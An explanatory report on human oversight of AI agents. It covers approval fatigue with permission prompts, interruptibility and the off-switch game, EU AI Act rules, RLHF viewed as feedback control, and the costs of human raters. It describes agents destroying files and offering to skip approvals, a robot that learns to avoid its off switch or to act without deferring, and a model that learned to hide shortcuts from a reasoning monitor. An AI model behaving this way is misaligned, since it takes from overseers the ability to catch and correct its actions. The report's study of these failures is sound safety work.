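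The researchers then analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, dated from February 2024 to March 2026. Human review was part of the problem in 105 of them. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the prompt lacked information they needed. Some reports involved both. Among the reports that described whether the damage could be repaired, 40% involved some permanent loss. People tend to report failures, so these figures can't show how often approval gates prevent harm.

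Prompts can be uninformative even to attentive users, because they typically show the command but not its effects. Approving `python3 setup.py`, for example, allows everything in that script, which the user may never have read. A routine command to build a program may also run code from an outside package that copies the user's passwords or keys. In another case from the study, Codex was asked to replace one word in a file. It displayed a dense line of shell script and offered not to ask again about the editing command in it, although the same command could change many other files.

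### Approval fatigue

People who face many prompts tend to stop reading them, which is called approval fatigue. Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of the commands are probably safe, so this rate doesn't prove that users are careless. Users also reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. Some of these rejections must be about preferences and not safety, as a user may want the program designed differently, but they show that users don't approve everything automatically.

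To test attention directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

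The company tested the same commands in auto mode, where a classifier reviews each action in the user's place. The classifier blocked 937 of them (89%), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers caught only 6 commands that the classifier missed, so using both would have stopped 943.

These results probably understate how careful people are with their own files, because the testers worked in an environment where a bad command couldn't destroy anything of theirs. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, since it published the study to explain why it was making auto mode the default. Its data from real use point the same way but are weaker evidence, because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4%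 of those in auto mode. The software developer Simon Willison accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval, but points out that it still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

Developers' own accounts are more flattering. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. About three quarters said they look more closely when an agent wants to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and more than half said they would never give an agent full administrator rights.

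### Experienced users approve more and interrupt more

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) looked at how people's supervision of Claude Code changes with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions. A turn runs from when Claude starts working to when it stops.

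Anthropic attributes this to a change in how people supervise. A beginner who approves every step has little need to interrupt, because each prompt is already a chance to object. An experienced user lets the agent work and steps in when something looks wrong. The technology news site The Decoder read the same figures more skeptically, reporting that experienced users give the agent more freedom but don't intervene much more often. The increase was four percentage points, which is consistent with both accounts.

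The figures don't show whether users interrupt at the right moments. Claude classified a sample of interruptions, and the largest share, 32%, were to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Interruptions to prevent damage may be a small share of the total. The study also compares users with different amounts of experience, and those who reach 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the beginning.

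### Bainbridge's irony

Supervising automated systems was a problem long before AI agents. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge wrote that designers of industrial plants automate tasks because they consider people unreliable, then leave people to monitor the machines and take over when they fail. But operators who rarely control the process by hand lose the skill to do so, and they know less about what the process is doing when they have to step in. Bainbridge also cited research showing that even a motivated person can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens.

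Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that AI agents make human oversight harder. Users must judge each action while pursuing their own goal, and the agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them. People who hand their programming to an agent also get less practice at the skills they need to check its work. The paper recommends deliberate pauses at important points, interfaces that help users regain an overview, and rotating supervisors. It draws mainly on research into other kinds of automation and does not test these measures with AI agents.

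### Rationing requests for attention

If each request uses up some of a reviewer's attention, an agent that asks less often could be safer. Turan (2026) explored this in *Oversight Has a Capacity* by simulating a reviewer who is perfectly reliable up to a certain number of requests, called the reviewer's capacity. Each further request lowers reliability by 2 percentage points, down to a minimum of 20%. With a capacity of 25, reliability falls to 60% at request 45 and 20% from request 65 onwards.

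Turan himself labelled 125 agent actions, most of them difficult to judge. An AI model scored the risk of each action, and the program sent every action above a chosen score to the reviewer.

| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
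| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Sending every action to the reviewer was never the safest policy. Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among harmless ones. When the program sent 88% of routine actions to a reviewer with a capacity of 25, 50 harmless actions gave the attack a 40% chance of success. When it sent 26%, the attack didn't start to work until there were about 100 harmless actions.

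As Turan makes clear, the simulation produces this pattern because it is built on the assumption that reviewers tire in this way. The drop from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's test supports the assumption that attention declines, but the testers missed most of the dangerous commands even at the start. Fewer requests would help reviewers like them only if the requests also became easier to judge.

Zhong and colleagues propose that the user review an agent's changes once, at the end. Their file system, YoloFS, holds all of the changes in a temporary area, where the agent can inspect the effects of each command and undo its mistakes. The user then accepts or rejects the changes that remain. YoloFS still asks the user for permission before the agent reads a sensitive file, because a password leak can't be undone. On 11 tasks with hidden harmful side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in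 8. In the other 3, the changes looked to the agent like part of the task, so only the user's final review could have caught them. On 112 routine tasks, YoloFS required fewer decisions from the user, and agents succeeded as often as before.

People could also write rules in advance. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. Rules written by the participants blocked fewer overreaching actions than approval of each action or automatic review by a model. Participants had set most of their rules to "ask", so they still had to make decisions during the day, and they approved most of the overreaching actions.

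In the auto mode of Anthropic's Claude Code, users no longer make most routine decisions. When a classifier blocks an action, Claude looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

### Stopping a system without teaching it the wrong lesson

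An interruption can affect what a system learns. Orseau and Armstrong's *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016) gives the example of a robot that can either sort boxes in a warehouse or carry boxes in from outside. Carrying is more important and earns a larger reward. But when it rains, a person has to switch the robot off and bring it indoors.

Suppose a robot earns 6 for sorting indoors and 10 for a carrying trip outside. It rains on half of the trips, and a person then switches the robot off to protect it, so it earns nothing. Trips outside therefore earn 5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors even on dry days. The person has unintentionally taught it to avoid the more useful job. In another setting, a system might learn to avoid the person who can switch it off.

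Orseau and Armstrong call a system safely interruptible if interruptions don't change what it eventually learns to do when nobody interrupts. This depends on how the system's algorithm values actions. For example, a robot might earn 10 by carrying a box outside, but sometimes be switched off once it gets there. Q-learning, a standard method, values going outside at 10 because it uses the best action available there. Sarsa, a related method, uses whatever the robot actually did next, including being switched off, so it values going outside at 5. Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that Sarsa isn't, although a small change to Sarsa fixes this. The proof requires that the robot sometimes completes the trip without interruption, because otherwise it would never learn what carrying the box is worth.

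Saunders and colleagues, by contrast, penalised blocked actions so that their agent would learn from the block. A designer therefore has to decide whether an interruption is a judgement on the system's behaviour or happens for some other reason.

### The off-switch game

Safe interruptibility keeps interruptions from teaching a system an unwanted lesson, but it doesn't give the system any reason to leave its off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues looked for such a reason in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016). In their model, a robot is designed to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can take an action at once, bypassing the person, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to allow it or switch the robot off.

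Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.6 and −20 otherwise, and being switched off is worth 0. If the robot acts at once, the average result is

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2

A perfect overseer allows the action only when it is good, so deferring yields 0.6 × 10 = 6. An overseer who makes the wrong decision 20% of the time blocks some good actions and allows some bad ones:

0.6 × 0.8 × 10 − 0.4 × 0.2 × 20 = 3.2

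Deferring is still the best choice, but the robot's confidence can change that.

| Probability that the action is good | Act at once | Switch off | Defer to a perfect overseer | Defer to an overseer who errs 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −11 | 0 | 3 | −0.4 |
| 0.6 | −2 | 0 | 6 | 3.2 |
| 0.95 | 8.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 7.4 |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 8 |

With a perfect overseer, the robot never does better by acting at once than by deferring. With the fallible overseer, acting is better when the probability that the action is good exceeds about 0.89. At 0.95, acting yields 8.5 on average and deferring yields 7.4, because the overseer would stop a good action more often than a bad one. The robot would defer at this probability only if the overseer got fewer than about 9.5% of decisions wrong.

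Later work looked more closely at overseers who make mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) stresses that the robot can't always trust the person to be rational. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the person isn't fully rational, a robot leaves the off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what the person wants. This is because a robot that is certain the action is good expects to lose by asking (2 in the last row of the table). The 2025 study concludes that developers shouldn't build AI systems on models that ignore uncertainty. An ordinary reward model ignores it by giving each answer a single score.

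The robot's uncertainty must also be accurate. Suppose it believes that the action is good with probability 0.95 when the true figure is 0.6. It acts, expecting 8.5, but gets −2 on average, while deferring would have yielded 3.2. Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) makes a similar objection. People most need a shutdown command when a programmer's error has given the robot a wrong idea of what they might want, but that same error may lead the robot to see no value in the command.

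Approval fatigue also weakens the argument. An overseer might allow every good action but, like Anthropic's testers, also let through 86% of the dangerous ones. At a probability of 0.6, deferring to this person yields −0.9, which is worse than switching off. In the game, a robot has a reason to wait for a person's decision only to the extent that the decision contains information.

### Legal and company rules

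The European Union's AI Act makes human oversight a legal requirement for high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people in charge must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it isn't working properly
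- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system safely with a stop button or similar procedure.

For most uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules specify what overseers must be able to do but barely address whether people can realistically do it at each decision. Even if a provider installs a stop button and displays all the right information, the overseer might still approve 97% of requests without reading them.

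Changes to the act in 2026 postponed these duties. For systems in listed areas such as employment and education, they apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027. Many everyday uses of coding agents fall outside the high-risk category, so the companies that make these agents still largely decide which approval gates to include.

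Microsoft has drafted a code of conduct for its models that ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*, a report in THE Journal (September 2026). Under the code, models must accept shutdown and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Unlike the robot in the off-switch game, a model that followed this code would stop even if it was confident that the person was making a mistake. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, but planned to use a revised version to guide its models' development from 2027.

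## How it compares with feedback control in engineering

In engineering, feedback control means measuring what a system does and using the measurement to correct it. *Feedback for physicists* (Bechhoefer, 2005) dates the first devices for regulating liquid levels to more than 2,000 years ago, and steam-engine governors to the 18th century. In 1948 the mathematician Norbert Wiener made feedback the central idea of a new field, cybernetics. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026) describes RLHF as a control loop in which the model is the system, human feedback is the signal and reinforcement learning is the controller. If this description is right, what engineers know about when feedback works and when it makes things worse should also apply to human supervision.

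### The parts of a control loop

A thermostat that can heat or cool a room is an example of feedback control. The set point is the temperature people want, say 20°C. A sensor, in this case a thermometer, measures the actual temperature. The error is the set point minus the reading. A controller turns the error into an instruction, and an actuator, the heater or cooler, carries it out. If the thermometer reads 17°C, the error is 3°C and the heater comes on. As the room warms up, the error shrinks and the heater puts out less heat.

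The controller doesn't need to know why the room is cold, because an open window, a frost and a weak heater all show up as the same error. Bechhoefer explains that engineers first put feedback into electronics for this reason. In the 1920s the strength of telephone amplifiers drifted, so some calls were too loud and others too soft. Engineers built amplifiers far stronger than they needed and used feedback to hold the output steady. Loop gain measures how strongly a loop responds to an error. With a loop gain of 99, a 10% drift in the amplifier changes the output by only about 0.1%.

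### Strong feedback follows the sensor

Write *L* for the loop gain. In steady conditions, the output is whatever the controller adds in response to the measured error, plus any outside disturbance:

output = *L* × (set point − sensor error − output) + disturbance

Solving for the output gives Bechhoefer's equation:

output = *L* / (1 + *L*) × (set point − sensor error) + disturbance / (1 + *L*)

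Suppose we count degrees from a set point of 0. On a hot afternoon the room would be 10 degrees too warm without cooling, and the thermometer reads 2 degrees too high.

| Loop gain | What remains of the heat | Effect of the faulty thermometer | Actual temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 5 | −1 | 4 |
| 9 | 1 | −1.8 | −0.8 |
| 99 | 0.1 | −1.98 | −1.88 |

At a gain of 99, feedback has removed nearly all the heat, but the room is now almost 2 degrees too cold. Anyone who looked only at the thermometer would think the loop was working very well, because the reading, 0.12, is closer to the set point than at any lower gain in the table.

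A sensor error affects the loop in the same way as a change in the set point. A thermometer that reads 2 degrees too high has the same effect as a person turning the dial down by 2 degrees. The share of the disturbance that remains and the share of the sensor error that reaches the output always add up to 1, so no choice of gain removes both.

Many controllers also add up past errors and keep adjusting their output until the reading matches the set point. This method, called integral control, removes any remaining effect of the disturbance. But with the faulty thermometer, it would leave the room exactly 2 degrees too cold.

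### Delay can turn correction into oscillation

An accurate sensor can still cause trouble if its readings arrive late. Suppose a room is 10 degrees too warm, and at each step the controller subtracts *k* times a reading of the deviation. With a fresh reading and *k* = 1, the deviation disappears in one step. With an old reading, the controller keeps correcting a deviation that has already gone:

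| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No delay | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reading one step old | 10 | 0 | −10 | −10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 0 | −10 |
| Reading two steps old | 10 | 0 | −10 | −20 | −20 | −10 | 10 | 30 | 40 |

With a delay of one step, the room swings between too warm and too cold for ever. With a delay of two, the swings grow. For a delay of *d* steps, the deviation dies away only if *k* is positive and

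*k* < 2 sin(π / (4*d* + 2))

The gain limit, above which the loop becomes unstable, is 2 with no delay, 1 with a delay of one step, about 0.62 with two steps and 0.15 with ten. A controller using old readings must therefore make smaller corrections, which also remove disturbances more slowly. Bechhoefer's rule of thumb is to keep the gain at or below half the limit.

Wiener applied this to people and machines in a 1960 article in *Science*. He warned that people may react too slowly to control fast machines, much as a driver may hit a wall before braking. If people can't step in before a fast and irreversible action is complete, he wrote, they had better be sure they gave the machine the purpose they really want. Small examples include a driver taking over too late from a self-driving system and a coding agent deleting a file before anyone reads the command.

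### RLHF as a control loop

The parts of the thermostat have rough counterparts in RLHF:

| Part | Thermostat | RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| Set point | 20°C | What people want from the model, which nobody has written down as a number |
| System | The room | The model |
| Sensor | The thermometer | Raters, and the reward model that predicts their judgements |
| Error | Set point minus reading | No exact counterpart, since the reward model gives a score and not a distance from a target |
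| Controller | The circuit that sets the heating | The training algorithm, such as PPO |
| Actuator | The heater or cooler | The changes to the model's weights |
| Disturbance | Hot or cold weather | New kinds of request, and side effects of earlier training |
| Loop gain | Heating or cooling per degree of error | How hard training pushes on the score, which rises with more steps or a smaller β |

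The sensor in RLHF has two stages, the raters, who can misjudge an answer, and the reward model, which can mispredict the raters. The loop equation suggests that harder training will make both kinds of error matter more. This fits the over-optimisation that Stiennon and colleagues found with summaries.

### A real controller, and a reversed sign

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, put an actual feedback controller inside RLHF. Working at OpenAI, they trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue stories in a chosen style and to summarise articles and Reddit posts. Raters picked the best of four outputs. The researchers noticed that training runs with the same β but different random starting points sometimes ended at quite different distances from the reference model, which made the results hard to compare. For some experiments,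 they therefore chose a target for the KL divergence and let a program adjust β:

error = (KL divergence − target) / target, with a maximum of 0.2 in either direction

new β = old β × (1 + 0.1 × error)

In one test the target was 8, so a divergence of 8.8 would give an error of 0.1 and raise β by 1%. A divergence of 16 would give an error of 1, but the error is capped at 0.2, so β would rise by 2%. Doubling β takes at least 35 adjustments. Small steps make sense because a new β affects the divergence only after some further training.

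Ziegler and colleagues start each adjustment from the previous β, so the corrections accumulate, as in integral control, although they call the method a proportional controller. β therefore settles only when the divergence reaches its target. Corrections to the penalty weight in Safe RLHF accumulate in a similar way.

The comparison with engineering is close here because people chose the set point as a number and a program can use the two models' probabilities to estimate the divergence without a rater. The method has since become less common. PyTorch's *AdaptiveKLController* documents a version for developers, but according to Lambert in *Lecture 10*, part of a course on post-training, most went back to a small fixed β. Many who train with verifiable rewards use no KL penalty. Lambert's group tried a small penalty on an agent that works through a computer's command line. It made breakdowns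 in training less severe but lowered the reward, so the group left it out of the final version.

The other control problem in the 2019 project came from a code change that accidentally reversed the sign of the reward, so training favoured the text that should have scored worst. A reversed reward usually produces gibberish, because it also rewards the model for moving away from ordinary text. But this bug also reversed the sign of the KL penalty, which kept the text fluent. Raters had instructions to give very low ratings to sexually explicit text, and the model soon wrote nothing else, even when it was continuing an innocent opening.

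A thermostat with reversed wiring would heat a warm room even if its sensor were accurate. Similarly, the raters' instructions correctly identified the worst text, but training used that information backwards. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after the run had finished. Raters in RLHF normally supply measurements and cannot stop training themselves. The researchers suggest letting any rater halt a faulty run through a mechanism like Toyota's Andon cord, which workers pull to stop a production line.

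A sensor can also reverse without a coding mistake. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) reports that training a leading reward model on 1,000 harmful preference pairs from one subject area inverted its preferences in seven other areas. The same data had a less complete effect on the language model the reward model was built from. A developer who then trained a chatbot on the inverted scores would repeat the 2019 accident.

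### When the sensor measures something close to the goal

Sensor errors in the same project did less obvious damage. For the story task, 5,000 judgements were enough. Raters preferred the trained model's continuations to the original model's 88% of the time for positive sentiment and 86% for vivid description. For summaries, the model was trained on 60,000 judgements and learned mainly to copy. It copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news articles, although it did learn to skip irrelevant openings.

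Raters preferred these summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% for news. They liked the output of a program that copied the first three sentences even better. Copying kept the summaries accurate. By the researchers' own check, 26 of 30 Reddit summaries and 29 of 30 news summaries contained only supported statements, compared with 6 of 30 for the original model on both. But raters were told to penalise inaccuracy and repetition, not copying, and Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some raters looked for copied sentences as a quick way to check accuracy. The feedback loop removed much of the inaccuracy, as a strong loop should, but it also reinforced the copying that raters seem to have used as a shortcut.

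The researchers failed to catch this partly because they collected judgements while the model was training. Fresh judgements seemed to help with summaries, though not with style. But checking the raters took time, and some bad judgements had gone into the reward model before anyone identified the person who made them. Ziegler and colleagues recommended collecting judgements in separate batches, with training paused in between. Developers later used similar repeated rounds. Batching makes the measurement older but more accurate.

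A recent accident at Google shows the same problem without depending on raters' mistakes. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts, such as passing a test without solving the problem behind it, accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the results:

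| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Words about shortcuts in the reasoning | Fell by 61% |
| Features of solutions that suggest a shortcut | Rose by 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the reasoning didn't mention | Rose from 11.2% to 36.4% |

A monitor that counted suspicious words would have recorded a large improvement while the behaviour got worse. If the solution features are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there were 126 shortcuts at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number that went unmentioned rose from about 11 to 46.

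In a comparable run without access to the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the change. Both runs were small experiments, and the faulty one was not part of any released model, so the size of the effect could differ elsewhere. A feedback loop acts on what it measures, whether people or programs do the measuring. Here, developers wanted fewer shortcuts, but the penalty also acted on descriptions of shortcuts. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Without that penalty, the reasoning remains a separate measurement that training doesn't directly change.

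### Correction or a perfect plan

Despite the accidents, the main argument for feedback still holds, which is that it requires much less foresight than getting everything right in advance. A ship that sets out on a 5,000-kilometre crossing with a heading wrong by one degree will miss its destination by about 87 kilometres if nobody checks the course. If the navigator takes a new bearing every 100 kilometres, with the same one-degree error each time, the ship will miss by less than 2 kilometres. Better calculations before departure would help, but they can't allow for winds that nobody has forecast.

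Some proposals for AI safety resemble a voyage without course corrections. They require developers to specify human values completely before a system starts to act, then preserve that specification through every later change. A small mistake at the start could grow, and nobody can anticipate every situation in which the system will have to apply those values. If developers can keep correcting the system, they need a reasonable starting point and a way to notice and reduce deviations. They don't need a full theory of how the model works, just as a thermostat can regulate a room's temperature without a model of how air moves around it.

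Corrections have to arrive in time, and some mistakes can't be corrected at all. Wiener's warning applies to those cases. Engineers also don't rely on feedback alone. Bechhoefer recommends combining it with feedforward, in which a controller acts on information available in advance. For example, if people are about to raise the set point from 20 to 25°C, the heater can start on a planned schedule, and feedback then corrects only the remaining error. Demonstrations and written instructions are similar to feedforward because they shape a chatbot's behaviour before anyone has judged its answers.

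Tests of AI systems usually show that a system behaved well under the conditions tested. Engineers can sometimes use control theory to prove that a system will stay within safe limits under any disturbance up to a stated size. In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) argues that alignment research should aim for guarantees of this kind and should state which layer of a system each one covers, from the hardware up to government regulation.

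His worked example has a set point, such as a target toxicity score. Training adjusts the weights, random noise disturbs each adjustment, and the score is a weighted sum of the model's weights plus more noise. Standard control methods can handle such a system. A language model is much less orderly, because the effect of changing one weight depends on the values of many others.

Perrier answers the objection that such methods are infeasible by pointing to stochastic control, which can offer limits that hold with high probability instead of certainty. This accounts for the randomness of language models but doesn't supply an accurate equation for how they behave, and a probability calculated from a poor equation may be badly wrong. For now, the approach looks more promising for parts of a system that people can describe exactly, such as the KL controller, than for a model's general behaviour.

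### Where the comparison breaks down

A thermostat's target is a number, such as 20°C, but people can't specify a good answer that way. They may not know what they want until they see it, and they may change their minds afterwards. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set achievable goals, including new ones later, and to reach them reliably. In engineering, people choose the set point outside the feedback loop, so a theory of the loop doesn't cover setting goals, which is half of this definition.

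A controller can make corrections without a set point. A thermostat without a dial could ask people whether the room feels better than it did ten minutes ago. It could still find a comfortable temperature by changing direction whenever they say no and taking smaller steps each time. Pairwise comparisons give a training algorithm this kind of information. The method depends on people mostly answering correctly and on one temperature suiting them all. The Bradley–Terry model makes the same assumptions about people's preferences.

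A more serious difference is that a thermostat stops when the error reaches zero, whereas RLHF trains a model to raise a score that has no natural stopping point. Suppose a reward model gives 2 points for each sentence of detail, while an answer with *x* sentences has a real quality of 2*x* − *x*²/10. Quality peaks at 10 with ten sentences, which score 20. A controller with a target score of 12 would stop at six sentences, where quality is 8.4. A controller that maximises the score would keep adding sentences even past 20, where the score is 40 but quality has fallen to 0.

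The faulty thermometer in the loop equation always reads 2 degrees too high, so even unlimited gain leaves the room only 2 degrees too cold. A reward model's errors, by contrast, can grow as training moves the model towards unfamiliar outputs, and quality can keep falling. The KL penalty sets a stopping point that depends on β, not on where quality peaks.

RLHF also closes its feedback loop far less often than a thermostat, which measures the room continuously. Anthropic's early chat project replaced its models about once a week, and a simple RLHF run collects judgements once and then trains against a fixed reward model. *Deep learning from a control vantage point* (Rodríguez Abella, Silvestre and colleagues, 2026) even describes the training of a neural network as an open-loop problem, meaning one without feedback. It treats the network's layers as successive moments in time and the weights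 as control signals. Training chooses those signals in advance, and they don't adjust to what happens as data passes through the network.

This is consistent with the description of RLHF as a closed loop, because the two accounts cover different processes. Feedback changes the weights when developers train the model again on new judgements. Between training runs, a released model's weights are fixed, so it can correct itself in response to feedback only within a conversation.

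Long delays in feedback matter less during training than in a heating system. A room keeps cooling between thermostat readings, but a developer can pause training, leaving the model's weights unchanged until the human judgements arrive. The delay becomes dangerous if training continues on old judgements or if the model is already in use. OpenAI withdrew its faulty ChatGPT update of April 2025 within days, but people had already been using it over a weekend.

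Unlike a room whose temperature is being measured, a model can learn to affect its measurements, as when the robot hand of 2017 looked to human judges as if it were grasping an object. A model can do this without intending to deceive. In Google's accident, the penalty favored reasoning that left shortcuts out, whether or not the model understood why. Some models also have considerable control over what they put in their reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Gemini models generally score higher than OpenAI's on a test of this ability, and that developers couldn't have compared Gemini 3.1 Pro on that test at its release because the test didn't exist yet.

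Perrier suggests using the branch of control theory that deals with opponents, which draws on game theory. It works best when engineers can list what an opponent can do, but a capable model may find unlisted ways to mislead people. But developers have some advantages over engineers. They can run the same test thousands of times, restore an earlier copy of the model, and look inside the network for signs of deception that don't appear in its answers, even if they can interpret only some of what they find.

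Engineers can also often calculate in advance whether a loop will be stable. They measure how a system responds to signals of different frequencies, then check that no signal returns at full strength and so late that the correction reinforces it. The standard theory applies to linear or nearly linear systems, in which doubling the input roughly doubles the response. Many other systems behave this way if changes are small enough, which is a good reason for developers to train in short stages and test after each one.

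But small amounts of data can have wide effects on a neural network, as the inverted reward model shows. A designer knows to keep *k* below 0.62 for the thermostat with a reading two steps old, but nobody has an equivalent figure for how far a language model can safely train before people need to judge it again.

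## What human supervision costs and how it is stretched

Nobody knows how far a model can safely train between rounds of human judgement, so the cautious course is to ask people often, and developers pay for every round. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues estimated that their raters cost only $36, because each choice took a few seconds. By 2025 AI companies were spending more than $10 billion a year on training data, according to rough estimates from investors and insiders in *Feeding the machine*, an article by Dzieza and Field for The Verge. About five companies accounted for most of that spending. The figure covers more than comparisons, and no good statistics exist to check it against.

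### What goes into the price

The cost of a set of judgements is roughly

(items needed / share of items kept) × raters per item × hours per judgement × hourly pay + management

Of the costs of human supervision, pay varies most. *AI Training Jobs & Remote AI Trainer Jobs*, from the job board AITraining.jobs, listed 3,262 hourly rates on 5 December 2026, with a median of $50 and a typical range of $35 to $150. Recruiters have offered civil rights lawyers $400 an hour, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). In law, medicine and finance, AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card* found one platform advertising $300 an hour and another $24, though a category that broad probably mixes very different jobs. These are all advertised rates, which don't show how many hours of work people get.

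Mercor, one of the largest firms that supply raters to developers, pays 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a reprint from The New York Times. That averages over $900 per person per week. Financial documents described in The Information's *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* show that Mercor's gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026. About 91% of it came from companies that build foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots. Mercor's margin can't be calculated from these figures, because the company was growing fast and the daily payments date from after the period the revenue covers.

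The cost of management is harder to estimate. Barber and Denain consulted 18 people at AI laboratories and their suppliers for a newsletter of the research group Epoch AI. One founder told them that finding experts isn't that hard, but managing them and checking their work is. Supervisors have to keep contractors motivated and make sure they aren't using a chatbot to do the work.

### A budget for 100,000 comparisons

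Suppose a developer wants 100,000 comparisons of chatbot answers, and a rater spends five minutes on each, enough to read a prompt and two medium-length answers and check a fact or two. Rating every pair once would take about 8,333 hours.

| Hourly pay | One rater per pair | Two raters per pair |
|---|---|---|
| $15 | $125,000 | $250,000 |
| $50 | $417,000 | $833,000 |
| $150 | $1.25 million | $2.5 million |

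Having a second rater judge each pair doubles the cost of rating without adding any pairs, but it helps the developer find unreliable raters and ambiguous questions. At $50 an hour, NVIDIA's minimum of three raters per pair would cost $1.25 million for 100,000 pairs. If the developer then discarded one pair in ten, it would have to start with about 111,000 pairs to end up with 100,000, and the cost would rise to about $1.39 million. These figures exclude management and the supplier's margin.

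These sums are large for a university but small for a leading AI company. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend around $19 billion on computing for research and development in 2026. The price of ordinary comparisons is therefore a weak reason for such companies not to collect them.

The objection is stronger for difficult work. A rater can compare two wedding notes in a minute, but an expert who judges a long legal memo has to look up the cases it cites, and one who judges a program has to run it and think about what could break it. Experts also charge more per hour. At two hours per judgement and $150 an hour, each comparison costs $300, so the $417,000 that bought 100,000 ordinary comparisons would buy only about 1,400 of these. As models take on longer tasks, developers get fewer judgements for their money. Some use AI to help people judge, which saves time only if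 people can rely on the help.

### The cost to raters

Low prices can mean that raters bear part of the cost. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet Workers Union, part of the Communications Workers of America, and the advocacy group TechEquity, examined this in the United States. Between April and July 2025, the two groups surveyed 160 people who do data work for AI and interviewed 15 of them. Respondents worked for 28 contractors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize. Some rated chatbot answers or search results, while others did related work such as content moderation.

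Respondents earned a median of $15 an hour and were paid for a median of 29 hours a week, which works out to $22,620 a year. Full-time employees earned $21 an hour and part-time employees $14.60. A quarter of respondents relied on public assistance, and 23% had health insurance from their employer.

Many workers also waited without pay. Two thirds spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. Someone with 29 paid hours at $15 and eight unpaid hours of waiting averages $11.76 an hour. An employer that pays only for completed tasks has little reason to reduce the waiting.

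Some of these conditions could also lower the quality of the judgements. More than half of the workers who were given an estimated time for each task said it was often too short to do the task accurately. In the whole sample, 87% said they were regularly assigned tasks they had not been adequately trained for. The median time with their current employer was one year, so contractors often have to train new people.

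The union that published the study has an interest in showing poor conditions. It tested the survey on its own members, then recruited respondents through social media and worker networks, which may have attracted people with complaints. The percentages therefore can't be applied to all US raters. Respondents also praised the work's flexibility, and some said that illness or disability made other jobs impractical. The $15 median that a mixed group of workers reported earning in 2025 isn't directly comparable to the $50 that platforms offered on the job board, often to specialists, in late 2026.

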